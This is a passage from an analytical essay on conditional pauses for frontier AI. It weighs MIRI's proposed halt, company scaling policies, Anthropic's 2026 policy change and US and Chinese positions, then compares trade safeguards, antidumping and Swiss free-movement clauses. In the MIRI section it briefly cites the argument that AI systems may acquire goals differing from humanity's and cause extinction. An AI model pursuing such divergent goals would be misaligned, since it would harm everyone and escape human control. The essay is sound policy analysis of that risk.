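Even if a trigger attracts lobbyists and campaigners, they might have demanded something else without it. In the 2018 study, countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies, usually under ordinary laws, significantly more often than countries with them. This simple comparison doesn't account for other differences between the two groups, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing down an emergency power creates the demand for it.

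The Covid-19 data also suggest that governments switch between the powers available to them. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by decree. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared governments with weak and strong powers to make law by decree, and the table gives the share of each group that declared a state of emergency.

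| Type of government | Extra power in an emergency | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Small | 79% | 41% |
| Democracy | Large | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracy | Small | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracy | Large | 57% | 20% |

In three of the four rows, governments that could rule by decree were less likely to declare an emergency. The exception was autocracies with small emergency powers, where governments that could rule by decree were more likely to declare one.

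If governments behave the same way with AI, leaving a trigger out of an agreement would shift much of the pressure to export controls, product safety laws and executive orders. A government could use any of these without first showing other countries that a model was dangerous and without saying when the restriction would end.

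## The objections of those who want a halt now and those who want no international limits

Supporters and critics of triggers disagree mostly about how a conditional pause would work in practice, so a better design could win over some critics. It would not satisfy two groups: people who want frontier development to stop now, who see a conditional pause as permission to continue, and people who want no international limits on AI, who see it as the first such limit.

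### MIRI's proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose compute cap Finke took as his starting point, has set out in detail what a halt would involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that current methods tend to produce systems whose goals differ from ours, and that a superintelligence with such goals could cause human extinction. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

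The agreement sorts training runs by the computation they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$, so both runs would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

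Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about \$500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about $7.9 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. They would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A small company could therefore carry out an unapproved run in its own office, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one there.

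Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability level by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the upper limit about 15 months after its release, when the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of four ($3^{1.26} \approx 4$). The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

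They don't expect governments to accept all this at once. The coalition would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then develop ways to check compliance, and adopt binding limits as political support grew. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is roughly the kind of measure that would come first.

Some people who want a halt object to the gradual approach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller steps that only keep a later shutdown possible. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

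Yet the draft treaty itself contains an emergency trigger. If monitoring of a permitted training run showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, a new international agency could order a pause to that run, or to every run of the same type, until it judged them safe. The agency's head could also change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it.

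People who want a halt can accept triggers as a backup once a ban on large training runs is in place. If the agency then missed a warning sign, the model involved would be fairly small. Under an agreement that allowed development by default, it could be the most capable model in the world.

### Why they won't wait for a signal

Scher and colleagues give several answers to the question "Why not wait and pause later?" The first is that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. A trigger needs a threshold, and if experts guess at it, the danger may begin below it.

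Capability tests also detect a dangerous capability only after someone has built a model that has it. Governments would then have to control the use of models as well as their training. If the model could automate AI research, it might find more efficient algorithms, which would partly offset any restriction on chips.

Meanwhile, companies would keep buying chips, and each new data centre would make a later pause harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government facilities probably didn't exist yet, but they expected governments to build them as they recognised the strategic value of superintelligence.

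How convincing this is depends largely on how bad a single miss would be. The safety test in the earlier example misses one dangerous model in ten. If developers build one dangerous model a year, the chance of missing at least one in five years is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. That may be tolerable if a miss means a few days of chaos in hospitals, but not if it means extinction. Acting on a warning from either of two independent tests with this miss rate would reduce the chance to about 5% but cause more false alarms.

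Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea of conditional pauses, is more optimistic about warnings. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he expected that stronger signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. If he is right, those signs could trigger a pause. Supporters of a halt may agree with him but still be unwilling to risk everyone's life on a warning that is only probable.

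### An agreement that no state will sign

The main objection to MIRI's proposed agreement is that it will stop nothing if no major power signs it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. They believe it would appear if leaders understood the risk, since even a 10% chance of extinction should make them act. But leaders may have heard that argument and rejected the 10% estimate.

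Christiano thought a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce risk more than company policies could. He also thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and he didn't want it to be the only option.

Suppose unrestricted development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A halt would remove the whole risk but has a 5% chance of adoption. A trigger would remove half the risk and has a 30% chance. If campaigners can work for only one of them, the expected reductions in risk are

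$$\text{halt: } 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{trigger: } 0.30 \times 5 = 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

Supporting a halt would be better than supporting a trigger if the halt had more than a 15% chance of adoption, or if a trigger would remove less than a sixth of the risk. People who want a halt tend to think that a trigger would remove very little of the risk.

They also fear that a trigger would make a halt less likely. In this example that matters little, because even a trigger that ruled out a halt altogether would lose only 0.5 points. But if a serious accident raised the chance of a halt from 5% to 50%, that chance would be worth 5 points, and a trigger that calmed the public at that moment could do a lot of harm. The objection is strongest if the best opportunity for a halt will come just after an accident, which is also when a trigger is most likely to be used.

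### The dispute over company scaling policies

Supporters of a halt can point to the "responsible scaling policies" that AI developers began to adopt in 2023. These early if-then commitments state when a company would pause until its protections improved. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, presented the policies as a first step and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

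Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that campaigners for a pause should support these policies. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea what would end it, and could ask companies to write that condition into their policies. Governments could then make the policies compulsory. He also thought companies would agree to them fairly easily, because the strictest limits would apply only to future models.

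Critics replied that a company pausing until it considered a model safe would face the same competitive pressure to resume as it had faced to build the model. They wanted an outside body to require proof of safety, without assuming that companies would ever be able to provide it.

Christiano agreed that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He expected them to make it easier, because published policies would show the public what companies considered dangerous, give critics something specific to criticize, and give governments procedures to copy. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold but would still leave a lot of risk.

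Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe thought the policies were already doing damage. They wrote that when they asked people to support a halt, they often heard that most AI safety experts disagreed with them and saw an acceptable way to continue. They said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also accused some safety researchers of hiding their support for a stop, and said companies were using the policies to "safety-wash scaling".

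This testimony comes from people with a strong interest in the question, but it describes quite precisely how a trigger could reduce pressure for a halt. Politicians who might have felt they had to choose between a halt and doing nothing could choose a policy that seemed moderate. One reader objected to the charge of dishonesty, pointing out that someone can want a \$20 minimum wage and honestly campaign for \$15 because it is more likely to pass.

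Another critic, who writes as simeon_c, compared the policies with risk management in industries such as nuclear power. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) objected that companies hadn't said how much risk they considered acceptable, so nobody could tell whether their safeguards were adequate. It proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" instead. Christiano conceded that people could reasonably complain if private companies called a 1% risk of extinction "responsible".

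### From Seoul to the end of Anthropic's pledge

For a while, governments built on the companies' policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including one from China, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds at which the risks from its models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But the companies set their own thresholds and faced no legal penalty for ignoring them.

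In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This supports Hubinger and Christiano's prediction that voluntary policies would lead to regulation. But the law doesn't require any company to stop at a given level of danger, which was what people who wanted a halt cared about most.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a version that dropped the pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leading developers are often only months apart, so that exception could cover most situations in which the pledge would have mattered.

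Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also argued that a company that fell behind would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai found similar reasoning in an Anthropic report that proposed that frontier companies in several countries pause together, subject to verification. The report said that a company pausing alone would fall behind without making AI much safer.

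Anthropic's critics could reply that competition was foreseeable. In 2023 simeon_c had already complained of a "white knight clause that kills commitments". Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe. Three years later, Anthropic treated competition from an ordinary developer as sufficient reason to loosen them.

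The episode also shows a drawback of the feature Hubinger had recommended. A promise that restricts only future models is easy to make because it has little immediate effect, but the company has more reason to drop it as those models get closer. An international trigger could have the same problem, since governments also find it easier to accept burdens that will fall on their successors.

The case is limited evidence against international triggers, though. Anthropic made its pledge alone and cited its rivals when it abandoned it, whereas a joint trigger would stop the rivals too. The case is better evidence that voluntary promises fail under competition than that conditional pauses do. Companies also paused some of their work after the incidents of 2026, so a company that drops a pledge may still stop in some circumstances.

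### Washington and Beijing reject outside limits

The leading AI powers are a greater obstacle to a halt than the companies. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

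He had been blunter in September, after Amodei called for a slowdown. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that talk of AI taking over was a "hoax". He added that people who spread such fears were helping those who didn't want American AI to succeed, possibly including China.

China's government also rejected the call. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development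 is paramount". Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026).

Each government thus suspects that a slowdown would help the other. Beijing has some grounds for this. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on advanced technology to China. An agreement that stopped both countries from training new models while denying China chips would hardly seem neutral to Beijing.

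Neither government objects to all oversight, however. Trump has issued an executive order calling on frontier developers to give the US government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* describes China as strictly controlling AI at home but reluctant to accept outside limits on development. Xi has even called for shared international rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both governments might therefore be much more willing to accept a trigger that each controlled on its own territory than one that let a foreign body stop their companies.

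### Permanent control and cheating

Opponents of international limits fear a ratchet, in which a temporary pause leads to permanent control. Supporters of a halt have in effect proposed such an escalation. MIRI's staged approach begins with confidence-building and ends with a ban that could last for decades.

But governments can take a step that resembles the start of MIRI's plan without following the rest of it. The United States and the Soviet Union took 24 years to go from a hotline to permanent risk reduction centres, and neither ended up under a world authority. Fear of such an authority is more reasonable when a trigger comes with an inspectorate than when it only obliges governments to talk.

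Opponents also expect rivals to cheat, which would leave the countries that comply behind. MIRI takes this risk seriously. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Replying to this objection, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition with control of the chip supply could hold back countries that refused to join. Members would offer outsiders access to computing power for approved uses and ban imports of AI services from those that stayed out. They would also forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or assist prohibited research anywhere in the world. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions, then use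 cyber operations, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip clusters.

These measures would make cheating harder, but they would also confirm the opponents' fear of permanent control. A government worried about foreign interference would not be reassured by a coalition that might sabotage its data centres. A short pause with light checks would be less threatening but easier to evade, so it is hard to design a trigger that meets both objections.

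Scher and colleagues admit that a future government could misuse centralised chips and the monitoring of researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. Their argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary, useful technology would be accepting surveillance to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

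### Whether leading firms gain

Critics with very different views suspect that AI companies want limits for their own benefit. Safety rules can favour large firms because much of the cost is the same for every company. If testing and audits cost \$50 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in \$50 billion, but half at one that brings in \$100 million.

In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, welcomed more time to assess the technology but suspected that the industry's proposals might be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation as pressure grew in Congress and among the public. She asked who would choose the evaluators working inside companies, and whether an industry-run body should make decisions that affect all of humanity.

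Ramos wants an independent public institution with the staff and money to oversee AI companies, so she isn't an opponent of limits. A suspicion like hers led Global Times to reject the proposed slowdown, but it led Leahy and Gabe to demand a halt. Proof that a company would profit from a trigger therefore wouldn't settle whether governments should adopt no trigger, a publicly run one or a complete ban.

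The suspicion also applies to some proposals much more than to others. A frontier developer could hardly profit from MIRI's agreement, which might bar it from training new frontier models for decades.

### Opposite predictions about political pressure

People who want a halt and people who want no international limits both think that a country that pauses alone gives away its lead, and that companies' promises are unreliable under competition. They also agree that inspectors and chip registers would make it easier to impose stricter controls later.

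The two groups disagree about which mistake would be worse. Supporters of a halt would rather lose decades of benefits from more capable AI than accept a 10% chance of extinction. Opponents of international limits think the danger is much smaller, or that falling behind a rival would be about as dangerous. The groups partly disagree about what AI will do, but even people who agreed on the probabilities could weigh safety, prosperity and national independence differently.

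The two groups also make opposite predictions about political pressure. Supporters of a halt fear that a trigger would reduce it because voters would assume that someone had the danger under control, while opponents of limits expect a pause to bring demands for another, longer one. Both could be right at different times, since a trigger might reassure people for years while it was unused, then alarm them the first time a government activated it.

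The companies' scaling policies and the Seoul commitments provide weak evidence about whether pause triggers reduce political pressure. They didn't prevent the later campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the campaign might have been larger without them. AI systems also became far more capable over the same period, which could have increased public alarm whatever the companies had promised.

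## Do safeguard clauses replace harsher measures? Trade and free movement

The main international trade agreement has had an escape clause since 1947, so there are decades of evidence on how governments use one. Countries that can suspend their promises seem to open their markets further, though economists dispute this. But governments under pressure have mostly avoided the official safeguard and used whatever other measures were easier to use.

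### How the trade safeguard works

The trade safeguard clause is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. A government may use it when imports of a product rise unexpectedly, partly because of its own tariff commitments, and cause or threaten "serious injury" to domestic producers. The Agreement on Safeguards, also in force since 1995, sets out the procedure in more detail.

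Suppose a country has promised to keep its tariff on bicycles at 5%. Imports then double in two years, and half the country's bicycle factories close. Before imposing a lasting safeguard, the government has to investigate sales, output, profits and jobs. It must show that imports caused the injury, and it can't blame them for damage caused by a fall in cycling. It may then raise the tariff or limit the quantity of imports, but only as much as the injury requires. The measure must normally apply to bicycles from every country.

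A safeguard may last up to four years, or eight if the government shows that the industry still needs it and is adjusting. If it lasts more than a year, the government must loosen it gradually. In an emergency, the government can impose a provisional tariff for up to 200 days while it investigates.

Under the original Article XIX, the government was also supposed to compensate exporters, usually by cutting a tariff on something else. If the two sides couldn't agree, the exporting country could retaliate on a similar scale. A country that lost \$50 million in bicycle sales might put tariffs on \$50 million worth of the other country's wine. The 1995 agreement bars retaliation for the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules. The exporting country can still retaliate during those years if imports have only gained a larger share of a shrinking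 market.

### Why governments avoided it

Before 1995, governments often asked exporters to limit their own sales. Japan agreed in 1981 to send no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States. These "voluntary export restraints" let an importing government single out one country, which Article XIX did not allow. They also gave exporters a form of compensation, because Japanese carmakers could charge more when fewer of their cars were available.

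In the 1970s, negotiators tried to bring these deals under the safeguard rules. According to Japan's trade ministry, METI, European negotiators wanted permission to target individual exporters, but developing countries refused, so the talks ended in 1979 without a new safeguard agreement. The 1995 agreement banned voluntary export restraints. The WTO's *Safeguard measures* calls them "grey area measures" and notes that governments had used them to protect makers of cars, steel and semiconductors.

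Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, found that governments mostly did not turn to the official safeguard, even though export restraints had been banned and compensation reduced. They had used Article XIX to protect an industry 150 times between 1947 and 1994, and they used the new agreement only 20 times between 1995 and 2000. They imposed 333 antidumping measures between 1995 and 1997 alone. From 1987 to 1994, they had imposed more than 700 antidumping measures and 18 safeguards.

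To impose an antidumping duty, an extra tariff on unfairly cheap imports, a government has to show only "material" injury, a lower standard than serious injury. It can target particular countries and companies, and it owes no compensation. It can renew the duty every five years as long as its investigators expect the dumping and injury to return.

Bown also thinks the WTO's procedure for settling disputes made antidumping attractive. A government that imposed a dubious duty could sometimes settle the resulting case by ending the duty and refunding the money, as Australia did after Switzerland complained about duties on coated paper. Australia's industry had been protected in the meantime. The antidumping rules also let foreign companies avoid a duty by raising their prices, which reduces imports much as an export restraint would.

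A government that uses a safeguard has to admit that its industry can't compete for now. With an antidumping duty, it can instead accuse foreign companies of cheating, which is easier to defend at home but more likely to cause resentment abroad. Similarly, if an AI agreement let a government pause its own companies' models only after admitting that they were dangerous, the government might prefer to restrict a foreign model as a security threat.

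### Whether escape clauses help countries open up

Antidumping is a kind of escape clause, since it lets a government exceed the tariff it promised. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, treat it as the trade system's main one. A government needs a domestic antidumping law to use it, so Kucik and Reinhardt could compare countries with and without one.

Countries with strong industrial lobbies may be more likely both to pass an antidumping law and to have high tariffs. To correct for this, Kucik and Reinhardt modelled the decision to adopt a law together with its effects. With this correction, countries with an antidumping law were significantly more likely to join the WTO. They also accepted lower tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice. This is the best evidence that an escape clause makes governments willing to promise more. It still depends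 on how well the model explains why countries adopt the law, because a reforming government might pass one and cut tariffs for the same reasons.

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2009* reviews several studies with less encouraging results. Michael Moore and Maurizio Zanardi studied 23 developing countries from 1988 to 2004 and found that those that had used antidumping more did not later cut tariffs more, and if anything cut them less. Another study estimated that 24 countries would have had 23% fewer antidumping cases between 1996 and 2003 if they hadn't agreed to cut tariffs in the negotiations that created the WTO.

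These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kucik and Reinhardt studied the effect of having the option, while Moore and Zanardi studied the effect of using it. A clause could persuade a government to sign an ambitious agreement and then let it take back part of what it promised.

The effect of antidumping duties on a trade reform depends on how much of the reform they reverse. Suppose a country cuts its tariffs on 1,000 equally important products from 30% to 10%, then adds an antidumping duty of 40 percentage points on 50 of them. The average tariff rises to 12%, and the country is still far more open than before. If it adds the duty to 600 products, the average rises to 34% and the reform has failed. Counting antidumping cases can't distinguish these outcomes, and Moore and Zanardi's results don't reflect how much trade each case affected.

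Case studies give some support to the optimistic view. J. Michael Finger and Julio Nogués studied seven Latin American countries that opened their markets, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. According to the WTO, they concluded that industry would not have accepted the reforms without a promise of protection against unfair competition. Governments also kept the reforms through later economic crises, unlike in earlier decades. Critics replied that the WTO had ruled against many of the measures these countries imposed. In the United States, trade-remedy laws are usually defended as a way to secure domestic support for open trade. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, argued that this defence ignores the disputes the laws cause abroad.

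The WTO report calls the statistical evidence "ambiguous", which seems fair. In a survey it cites of 74 regional trade agreements, only nine abolished antidumping measures between members and only five abolished safeguards. The members of those agreements tended to be closely integrated. European countries, for example, sent money to poorer regions, which reduced the need for tariffs against each other. Compensating those who lose from trade can therefore relieve some of the pressure for restrictions.

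### From compensation to proof

Rosendorff and Milner's model relies on a penalty to stop governments from using an escape clause too often. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Making and bending international rules*, considers more generally how treaties can allow for unexpected events without inviting abuse. In an earlier article, *Seeking Escape* (2009), he argued that trade agreements had moved away from requiring compensation and towards what he called an "appeal to exception", in which a government using an escape clause had to show that its circumstances were exceptional.

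Requiring a government to prove that it faces an emergency, instead of requiring compensation, helps poor countries, which may have little to offer. It also deals with governments that exaggerate, provided that someone can check their claims. But if the standard of proof is too high, a government with a real emergency can't meet it either.

By 2009, no government had managed to justify a safeguard challenged at the WTO, according to the organization's report. Governments had particular trouble proving that imports, rather than something else, had injured their domestic industries. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, a summary from the University of Turku, argues that safeguards stopped being an effective way to deal with protectionist pressure because of these defeats and the easier rules for antidumping.

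### The American steel safeguard of 2002

Dozens of steelmakers in the United States went bankrupt between the late 1990s and 2001. President George W. Bush asked the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to investigate whether imports were injuring the industry. It divided steel producers into 27 industries. *United States – Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, an analysis in the *World Trade Review*, reports that the commission found no injury from imports in 15 of them. It found injury or a threat of injury in eight and split evenly on four. American law let Bush act only on those 12.

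In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed steel tariffs of 8% to 30% for three years. The highest rate, on products such as flat-rolled steel, was due to fall to 24% in the second year and 18% in the third. He exempted Canada, Mexico and most developing countries.

Eight WTO members complained, including the European Union, Japan and China. A panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the main findings in November. Among other faults, the commission had counted imports from countries that Bush then exempted. The EU was ready to put tariffs on about \$2.2 billion of American goods and had chosen some from states that mattered in the next presidential election. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December 2003, about 20 months after they began.

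The safeguard arguably worked as intended. Steelmakers got help when they were weakest, and the United States stayed in the WTO and complied with the ruling. In August 2002 Congress also gave Bush the additional power he wanted to negotiate trade agreements. The House of Representatives had passed that bill by only three votes, and it might have been harder to pass if he had refused to help the steel industry.

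Governments also learned from the episode that using a safeguard could end in a humiliating defeat. The United States didn't use the global safeguard again until January 2018, when it imposed tariffs on washing machines and solar panels. Two months later, it protected steel under a different law.

### Security tariffs since 2018

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president limit imports that threaten national security. The law does not require serious injury to an industry and sets no end date for the limits. The United States defended the tariffs under Article XXI of GATT, which lets a member protect its essential security interests in wartime or another emergency in international relations, and argued that each country could judge for itself whether the article applied.

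The EU and several other members argued that the US steel tariffs were safeguards, which would have entitled them to retaliate quickly. A WTO panel rejected that argument in 2023 in a case about Chinese retaliation. The United States had avoided the conditions attached to safeguards by calling its tariffs a security measure.

In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the United States on the main question, finding that its steel and aluminium tariffs broke the rules and that no emergency in international relations justified them. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges, and the tariffs stayed in place. In March 2025 Trump ended countries' exemptions from the steel tariff and raised the aluminium rate to 25%, and in June he raised the general rate on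 both metals to 50%.

Trump also used a 1977 law on national emergencies to impose tariffs on most countries in 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise tariffs. Within days, Trump imposed a 10% tariff under a different law, which allows tariffs for up to 150 days.

These tariffs are good evidence that a safeguard can't restrain a government that has easier options, but weaker evidence that the safeguard caused the harsher measures. Trump wanted tariffs for several reasons, including revenue and bargaining power, so a more generous safeguard probably wouldn't have satisfied him.

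The American tariffs also put pressure on other countries. The EU feared that steel shut out of the United States would end up in Europe, so it introduced its own safeguard in 2018. This let in a certain amount of steel tariff-free and put a 25% tariff on the rest. Under WTO rules, it had to end by 30 June 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace it with a tougher system that would cut the tariff-free amount by 47% and double the tariff on the rest to 50%. The EU kept to the time limit, but Europe's steelmakers still wanted protection when the safeguard ran out.

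### The farm safeguard in the EU-Mercosur agreement

Two recent European safeguard clauses are a more direct test, because governments wrote them partly to calm opponents at home. The first is in the EU's trade agreement with four Mercosur members: Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. European farmers feared cheap South American food, and France led the governments that opposed the deal.

The Commission first proposed opening an investigation when imports of a sensitive product rose by 10% in a year. In December 2025 the European Parliament voted 431 to 161, with 70 abstentions, to lower the threshold to an average of 5% over three years. According to FreshPlaza's *EU Parliament backs safeguard clause for Mercosur imports*, Parliament also wanted faster investigations and action against imports that didn't meet European production standards.

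The final regulation kept the 5% threshold. Sliven.net's *Меркосур: Парламентът одобри предпазни клаузи*, a Bulgarian reprint of Parliament's press release, reports that import prices must also be 5% below the domestic price and lists beef, poultry, eggs, citrus fruit and sugar among the sensitive products. If both conditions are met and the imports are harming European producers, the EU can temporarily withdraw the lower tariffs. Atlasinfo's *Accord UE-Mercosur : le Conseil de l'UE adopte des clauses de sauvegarde* reports that investigations may take up to four months, but the EU can impose provisional measures within 21 days in an emergency.

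Ordinary trade could reach the volume threshold. If EU imports of a product had averaged 200,000 tonnes over the past three years, another 10,000 tonnes would be enough. The agreement's quota for beef alone is 99,000 tonnes (Petrov, 2026, *EU-Mercosur Trade Deal and Its 99,000-Tonne Beef Quota*), though some of that may replace beef that Mercosur already sold to Europe. Crossing the threshold only starts an investigation, but frequent investigations would give farmers regular occasions to demand protection.

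Parliament approved the regulation on 10 February 2026 by 483 votes to 102, with 67 abstentions. By then the Commission had promised farmers not only the safeguard but also 50% more audits in countries that export food to the EU, in a statement attached to the European Parliament's *Bilateral safeguard clause of the EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement* (2026). It also promised a task force on import controls and closer alignment of the rules on pesticides.

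The clause probably helped the deal survive, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other concessions. EU governments approved the signing on 9 January, with France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voting against. Italy's support was decisive, and it came after the Commission had also offered farmers earlier access to EU money.

The opponents kept trying to block the agreement. On 21 January, four days after the signing, Parliament voted 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was legal, which prevented Parliament from ratifying it in the meantime. The Commission could still apply the trade part provisionally, and has done so since 1 May. A large majority of Parliament wanted the safeguard, but about half its members also wanted a chance to stop the agreement altogether.

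MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) reported that part of the farming sector was still opposed six months later, and that the court's opinion might not come until early 2028. Monteiro's *EU-Mercosur Trade Deal on Trial* (2026) described growing uncertainty from court challenges and new disputes. One dispute concerned an EU ban on Brazilian meat, which Brazil's ambassador called a "problem" for the deal, according to Euronews' *Brazil meat ban a ‘problem’ for EU-Mercosur deal, ambassador warns* (2026). The farm safeguard can't have been the basis for the ban, because it only allows the EU to withdraw tariff preferences. The ban might have had good health reasons, so it doesn't prove that farmers had found a way round the safeguard.

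MercoPress' *Mercosur voices concern over EU restrictive trade measures* (2026) reports that Mercosur's presidents objected to existing and planned EU trade restrictions in general at a summit in Montevideo on 4 December. Trade under the EU-Mercosur agreement had nonetheless started strongly. So far, the safeguard clause has helped keep the agreement in operation but has not ended the campaign against it.

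### Switzerland and free movement

Switzerland isn't an EU member, but since 2002 an agreement has gradually given EU citizens the right to live and work there. The agreement included a temporary escape clause that let Switzerland limit new permits if their number rose more than 10% above the average of the previous three years.

The Swiss government used the clause in 2012 for workers from eight central and eastern European countries, and extended it to most other EU countries in 2013. In February 2014, 50.3% of voters nevertheless approved an initiative from the right-wing Swiss People's Party that required annual limits on immigration. The clause had not relieved enough pressure to prevent this, perhaps because its limits were brief and had little visible effect on immigration. It may still have won over some voters, and the result was so close that winning over a few more would have defeated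 the initiative.

After the safeguard clause failed to prevent the restriction, parliament eventually softened it through ordinary politics. It implemented the initiative without annual limits on EU citizens, mainly by giving registered jobseekers in Switzerland an advantage in applying for some jobs. The People's Party then tried to end free movement, but 62% of voters rejected that in 2020.

In December 2024, Swiss and EU negotiators finished work on a new package of agreements that includes a more permanent safeguard. If free movement causes serious economic or social problems, Switzerland can ask a joint committee for permission to limit it. If the committee doesn't agree, Switzerland can go to an arbitration tribunal. The EU may respond with measures of its own if Switzerland's limits upset the balance of the agreement.

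The Swiss government's draft law would require it to consider using the safeguard when any of these thresholds is crossed within a year:

| Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Net immigration from the EU | 0.74% of the population |
| Increase in cross-border commuters | 0.34% of total employment |
| Rise in the unemployment rate | 30% |
| Rise in the share of people on social assistance | 12% |

The People's Party had already collected signatures for an initiative with a much blunter trigger. The initiative, against a "Switzerland of ten million", requires the government to act if the population passes 9.5 million before 2050, for instance by restricting asylum and family reunification and seeking exceptions or safeguards in international agreements. If the population passes 10 million and other measures do not bring it back down within two years, Switzerland must end the free movement agreement.

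One trigger is based on the rate of immigration and the other on the size of the population. Switzerland had about 9.05 million residents at the end of 2024. If net immigration from the EU stayed just below 0.74% a year, and nothing else changed the population, the population would pass 9.5 million in about seven years and 10 million in about 14, but immigration would never cross the first threshold in the government's draft. The safeguard might therefore satisfy someone who worries about a sudden influx, but not someone who thinks the country is already too crowded.

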